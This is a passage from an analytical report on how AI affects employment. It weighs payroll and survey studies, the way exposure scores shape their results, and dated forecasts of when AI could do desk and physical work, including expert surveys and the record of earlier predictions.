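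The decline's start before November 2022 is harder to dismiss. In the ADP records, employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones early in the pandemic, then lost that gain by November 2022. It has since fallen to about 17 points below its relative level in 2018 and 2019. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the pandemic boom were only unwinding, the decline should have stopped at the old level. But if some slower change was already reducing employment in these occupations, the decline would have passed that level even without AI.

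The two sets of findings are less contradictory than their headlines suggest. Unemployment insurance records mostly cover people who have lost a job, and a graduate who hasn't found one usually can't claim benefits. The payroll records show a problem in hiring, which Frank and colleagues' main data would miss. Their LinkedIn data cover first jobs, but only those that started by December 2024.

### Unemployment, pay and hours

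Anthropic looked for a rise in unemployment using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. It compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30% with none. The gap between their unemployment rates has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. Anthropic estimates that it could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so the result rules out a large rise but not a small one.

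For young workers, Anthropic's results partly match the payroll data. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat, but 22-to-25-year-olds started jobs in these occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant. Many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation on record, so they don't appear in the unemployment figures for any occupation.

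Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the same government survey to compare the winter of 2022–23 with that of 2024–25. They found that occupations with larger increases in exposure had lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. To measure exposure, they had LLMs estimate what percentage of each task AI could do at five stages, from machine learning before ChatGPT to autonomous agents. For customer service representatives, the estimate rose from about 50% for early chatbots to over 80% for later models. The survey isn't designed to be representative of individual occupations, so they limited the analysis to the larger ones.

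Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records of their earnings and hours up to December 2024. They asked workers about chatbot use instead of inferring it from an occupation's score. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, and workers reported benefits, but the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours. Their earlier paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 2% after two years and found no effect for heavy users or early-career jobs.

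This is strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots in Denmark. It would not reveal a change that affected users and non-users equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring. The records also end before software agents became common at work.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, July 2026) compares changes in employment and wages across American occupations between 2019 and 2024. Occupations with high Copilot applicability scores grew in both employment and wages. Occupations that Frey and Osborne rated at high or moderate risk of automation had weaker employment growth than low-risk ones, although their wages also rose. Most of the period came before workers could use chatbots, and it includes the whole pandemic, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI's effects.

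### Why the results depend on the exposure score

The studies differ in how they sort workers as well as in what they measure.

| Study | How it sorts workers | Result for the more exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2023 scores, in fifths | Employment at ages 22–25 is 19% below that of less exposed peers |
| Anthropic | Observed exposure, top quarter against zero | No clear rise in unemployment |
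| Frank and colleagues | 2023 scores for 22 broad groups | Risk of unemployment rose from early 2022, then levelled off |
| Dominski and Lee | LLM-rated scores that change as AI improves | Lower employment, higher unemployment, shorter hours |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers' and employers' use of chatbots | No effect on earnings or hours |
| *Rethinking Automation Risk* | Copilot applicability scores | Employment and wages grew |

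Exposure scores determine which workers are in the comparison group. Anthropic compares exposed workers with people such as cooks and bartenders, whose unemployment rose sharply in 2020. If the researchers had compared office workers with nurses or electricians instead, the trend before ChatGPT would have looked different, and the result afterwards might have too.

Scores also mix different kinds of AI use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people hand tasks to Claude, but not where they mostly use it for help. Estimates based on a score that counts both uses equally, such as beta, would average these two results. Anthropic's score gives automated use twice the weight of help, but it depends on who uses Claude.

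Changing the exposure score doesn't always change the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures, including Felten's and the Copilot scores. With each one, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grew in the least exposed. The Chicago paper found employment growth using the same Copilot scores, so the choice of score can't explain the difference. That paper counts workers of all ages, and the ADP records also show employment growing in exposed occupations when all ages are included.

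Frank and colleagues argue that researchers need records that link workers to firms and to the AI those firms use, and that better scores won't settle the question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't connect workers to their firms' AI use with their current data, because ADP's records don't identify the firms. They found that employment of exposed young workers fell most steeply in the states that use Claude most, by about 19% for the most exposed fifth. These states may also differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

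### Employment as evidence of what AI could do

An employment study can show no effect even if AI could do a great deal. Suppose AI could halve the time billing clerks need for tasks that fill 40% of their day, a potential saving of 20% of their hours. If 30% of clerks use AI, and they use it for half of those tasks, the actual saving is

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 3%

If employers turned a third of that saving into job cuts, they would employ 1% fewer clerks. Clerks' unemployment rate would rise by at most about one percentage point, roughly the smallest difference that Anthropic's comparison can detect. An estimate that AI could save 20% of clerks' time is therefore consistent with a finding that their unemployment hasn't clearly risen.

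A null result is much stronger evidence against claims about what AI has already done. Anthropic calculates that if the most exposed 10% of workers had all lost their jobs, unemployment among the most exposed quarter would have risen from 3% to 43%. Even a doubling from 3% to 6%, the same proportional rise as in the Great Recession, should be visible, and no rise of that size has occurred.

Finding no effect on employment would also be evidence against a claim that AI can do a job if people already used AI for most of it, demand for the work had not grown, and enough time had passed for firms to reorganise. Few occupations meet all of these conditions yet. Programmers come closest to using AI for most of their work, but demand for software may be growing, which could keep employment up even if AI saves a lot of labour.

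A fall in employment is also indirect evidence of what AI can do. Employers may cut hiring because of interest rates and blame AI, or stop hiring because they expect future systems to do the work. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment relevant to the second possibility. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

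Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall, that wouldn't mean AI can do 19% of young workers' jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If a firm needs 2% fewer people and gets there only by hiring fewer young workers, who are a tenth of its staff, it will employ 20% fewer of them.

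## Forecasts that name a date

An exposure score doesn't include a date. The accounts clerk's beta of 0.4 doesn't show when someone will build the software that some of the tasks need, when AI will be able to do the rest, or when an employer will act on either development.

Forecasts that name a year differ in what they expect by then. According to Robusto's *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect* (2025), McKinsey predicted in 2023 that automation would take over tasks filling about 30% of American working hours by 2030. Two years later, the firm's research arm estimated that existing machines could in theory cover 57% of hours. Both could be right, because the 30% is a forecast of how much automation will be used and the 57% is an estimate of what machines are able to do. One participant in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* expected AI to have the abilities needed for 30% annual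 economic growth in 10 to 15 years, but expected the growth itself in about 20.

### The case for nearly all desk work

In May 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work", provided developers had enough of the right data. He thought a "drop-in white collar worker", an AI system that could take on an office job as a new employee would, was very likely within two years and almost certain within five. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic researchers predict a ‘pretty terrible decade’ for humans*, misquoted this as a "drop in white-collar workers", which turned a claim about what AI could do into a forecast of job losses.

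The argument for a very high share of jobs needs three premises:

- Employers can record computer work as data.
- Transformers trained on enough of that data will do the work to a professional standard.
- Once AI can do the work in a job, a firm no longer needs a person in that job.

If all three hold, AI could do nearly every job that consists of desk work.

A billing clerk's day at a computer consists of what appears on the screen and what the clerk types, clicks and says on the phone. Software can convert all of this into tokens, so a transformer could learn to predict the clerk's next action from recordings, as it learns to predict the next word from text. Douglas imagined what would be possible "if you could pre-train on every screen in America". He and Trenton Bricken, a colleague at Anthropic, argued that collecting the data would be worthwhile even if developers had to teach the model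 every task separately, because the cost would be tiny compared with workers' salaries.

Recordings leave out what the clerk knows but never types, such as which customers always pay after the second reminder. Employers would also have to hand over confidential records, and their staff might object. But developers have made much progress without recording every screen, so this premise may matter less than Douglas assumed.

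The evidence on whether AI can reach a professional standard has become much stronger since 2025. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, at least as good as the professional's in 83% of GDPval comparisons. A success rate of about 78% would be enough to halve the working time of an expert who checks every product and redoes the failures.

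Mertens and colleagues forecast model performance from their tests of text-based tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people around an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, that had risen to more than 70%. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

A rough calculation shows where such a figure comes from. A 60% success rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, and a 70% rate means odds of about 2.3 to 1, so the odds grew by a factor of about 1.56 in five quarters. At that pace, they would reach about 11 to 1 at the start of 2030, a success rate of 92%. The forecast covers only tasks that a model can do in text, and it applies to work of "minimally sufficient quality", a lower standard than matching an experienced professional.

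The main doubt about this premise, raised by Patel, is whether progress would slow as tasks became longer. Developers improve models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and the reward for a longer task takes longer to arrive. Bricken replied that models could practise the hard parts separately, as people do. Douglas argued that long tasks are in some ways easier to judge, because it is obvious whether a website works and whether people like it, but conceded that progress in biology would depend partly on how fast cells grow.

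Office work varies in the same way. A billing clerk finds out within days whether a customer accepts a corrected invoice, while a tax adviser may not find out for years whether a plan survives an audit. AI should therefore improve faster at the clerk's work than at the adviser's. This fits the gains so far, which have been fastest in programming and mathematics, where a program can often check the answer. Tawil lists other reasons people give for expecting slow change, including unreliable output, unusual cases and models' limited ability to learn on the job.

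The premise that employers can do without the person is the weakest. A profession can grow while software learns to do its best-known task, as radiology has. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Output per person rose, but human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they now spend time monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them.

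Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its managers look more for judgement and autonomy than for technical expertise. The evidence partly supports Douglas, since some kinds of job seem to be shrinking relative to others. But it comes from one AI company in a boom, and a firm with flat sales might have used the same gains to cut staff.

Robusto warns that people may not be able to count on the new supervisory work. Earlier machines could do only the tasks their designers built them for, but AI "can potentially learn to perform the very tasks that its existence creates". If agents learn to check other agents' work reliably, the bottleneck at Anthropic will move or disappear.

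Even then, the share of jobs lost would probably be smaller than the share of work that AI takes over. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The economy grows by 15% a year, and some displaced workers find jobs in other occupations. These figures depend on an assumed pace of AI progress and are not a forecast.

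### The limit set by physical work

Even if all three premises hold, they apply only to work that people do through a computer. The share of jobs that can be done from home gives a rough idea of how many jobs that covers. In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman used O\*NET's surveys to rule out occupations whose workers, for example, spend every day outdoors or mainly operate vehicles. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of American jobs and 46% of wages.

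The 37% figure is a reasonable starting point for the share of whole jobs that AI without a body could take over, but it isn't a strict limit. It is too high if some of those jobs need a person for other reasons. Teachers, for instance, count as able to work from home, but schools that taught by video in 2020 still needed them.

The 37% figure is too low as a measure of work, because people who can't work from home also do a lot of paperwork. A nurse has to be on the ward but spends part of the shift writing notes. Yee and colleagues at McKinsey estimate that 65% of American working hours need no physical abilities.

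Robots could raise both limits. Engineers can control a robot with a transformer by converting its movements into tokens, as they do with text. They train the network to predict the next small movement from camera images and a written instruction. Given enough examples, the rest of the argument about desk work would also apply to physical work.

Douglas argued that robots lag behind AI programmers mainly because developers could train models on the huge amount of code on the internet but had no comparable record of people's movements. Douglas thought that with motion recordings of a reasonable fraction of the population, robotics would be on track to advance as fast as software engineering. Bricken was more cautious and pointed out that opening a door was still really hard for robots. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier for computers than the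 movements people make without thinking.

Data would not remove every obstacle. A company can run as many copies of a software agent as its computers can handle, but every roof needs a physical robot that somebody has to build, transport, maintain and insure. McKinsey's estimate includes existing robots and still leaves 22% of all hours as physical work that none of the machines it counted could do. Douglas expected AI to be able to do office work about a decade before it could do physical work, which implies that physical work would remain out of reach into the late 2030s.

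### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. They asked one group when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined answers imply a 50% chance, for this survey and two earlier ones.

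| Question | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Yet the 2023 survey's dates for the two are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time firms would need to adopt the technology. But both versions of the question instructed respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the question excluded that time.

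Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they point to differences in how they asked. Before estimating when every occupation would be automated, respondents had to give estimates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. That probably made them think of difficult cases. The researchers also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but only in the question about tasks.

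Forecasts of the same event vary with how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of happening, and the other half for the probability that it would happen within periods such as 10, 20 or 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first method put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057.

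Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. To turn these answers into a single date, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement. Averaging can also hide how much people disagree, and the individual answers varied widely.

Some survey forecasts are too vague to check. Epoch AI describes a 2018 survey in which people at three machine-learning conferences estimated that AI could already automate about 20% of tasks and would be able to automate about 60% within ten years. Individual ten-year forecasts ranged from 10% to 100%. The survey didn't define "automatable", so in 2028 two people could look at the same economy and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

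### The June 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run for a US intelligence agency. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

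To count as AGI under the panel's definition, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

1. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this definition demanding. An AI that outperformed the best professionals in 199 of 200 desk occupations would not meet it, although it could already do most desk work. An AI that did a billing clerk's job only as well as an average clerk would also fall short, even though that might be good enough for most employers. The date is therefore closer to when AI will master the hardest desk job than to when it could do half of all desk jobs.

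The cost condition is looser. An AI that costs $120 an hour would still qualify if it could do the work of a clerk who earns $24 an hour, though no firm would switch to it.

The dates also depend on an assumption that news reports can easily lose. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median year if it does. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about

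0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

Assuming again that AGI arrives this century, experts put the chance at 75% by 2065, which makes the overall chance by then 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% earlier, around 2057. That date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

The panel's members also predicted AGI only indirectly, by estimating whether more than half of the panel would agree that it exists. Someone who thinks that AI will meet the definition in 2035, but that colleagues will take ten years to accept it, should answer 2045. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* includes a note that the institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error involving this kind of question.

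Experts' forecast dates have moved less over the long run than in some recent years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. None of these surveys used the same definition as the 2026 panel, so the differences between them can't be used to measure how far opinion has shifted.

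Changes of mind are easier to see in individual forecasters who use a consistent definition. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) follows several of them. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. These shifts suggest that a precise-looking date can depend heavily on the latest news.

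Expectations also depend on where people work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. The staff know more about what new models can do, but they also work for a company that sells them, and many do the programming that AI handles best. Their answers are more useful as a forecast for software companies than for hospitals or building firms.

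### How earlier forecasts turned out

Before Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate, the best-known warning of this kind was about offshoring, the movement of jobs to other countries. In *How Many US Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2009), the economist Alan Blinder scored more than 800 occupations by how easily someone abroad could do the work. He concluded that 22% to 29% of American jobs were or would become potentially offshorable "within a decade or two", but he did not estimate how many would actually move abroad.

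Companies moved some of this work abroad, but nowhere near a quarter of American jobs. In 2019 the unemployment rate fell to its lowest level in about fifty years. Low unemployment doesn't prove the jobs stayed, since people may have found different ones, but it does rule out the mass unemployment some readers of such estimates feared.

Blinder's estimate is a useful test of the third premise in Douglas's argument. A trained accountant in a country with lower wages is already something like a drop-in remote worker, who has general intelligence and can learn on the job. For years, many firms could have hired such people but chose not to, presumably because of the difficulty of coordination, confidentiality rules and the value of having staff nearby. AI may overcome some of these obstacles, since it costs far less, works at any hour and is available in almost unlimited numbers. But firms that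 kept their accountants despite cheaper labor abroad might also keep them for a while after cheaper software becomes available.

Forecasts of what AI itself can do have erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

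| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's own, for the FrontierMath benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters, for work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, for a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

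Todd's rule of thumb is that things company leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months. If the drop-in worker Douglas forecast within five years also took one to three times as long, it would arrive between 2030 and 2040. But a rule drawn from six-month promises may not work for longer ones, and Todd was scoring forecasts about AI, not office jobs.

Todd's finding has independent support. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament also underestimated AI's scores on several benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated them most. But AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts from a 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, though too low on revenue. Those forecasters had chosen to take part, and half of them expected AI to do every task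 better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that nearly three-quarters of them had professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. Their accuracy over one year is some reason to trust their longer forecasts, but it can't confirm a date five years away.

The large misses in the table concern mathematics, which is unusually easy to check. The miss on AI's use at work was much smaller, at 1.7 percentage points. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP and employment. This record is good evidence for moving the dates for AI's abilities earlier, but not for moving the dates for job losses earlier by as much.
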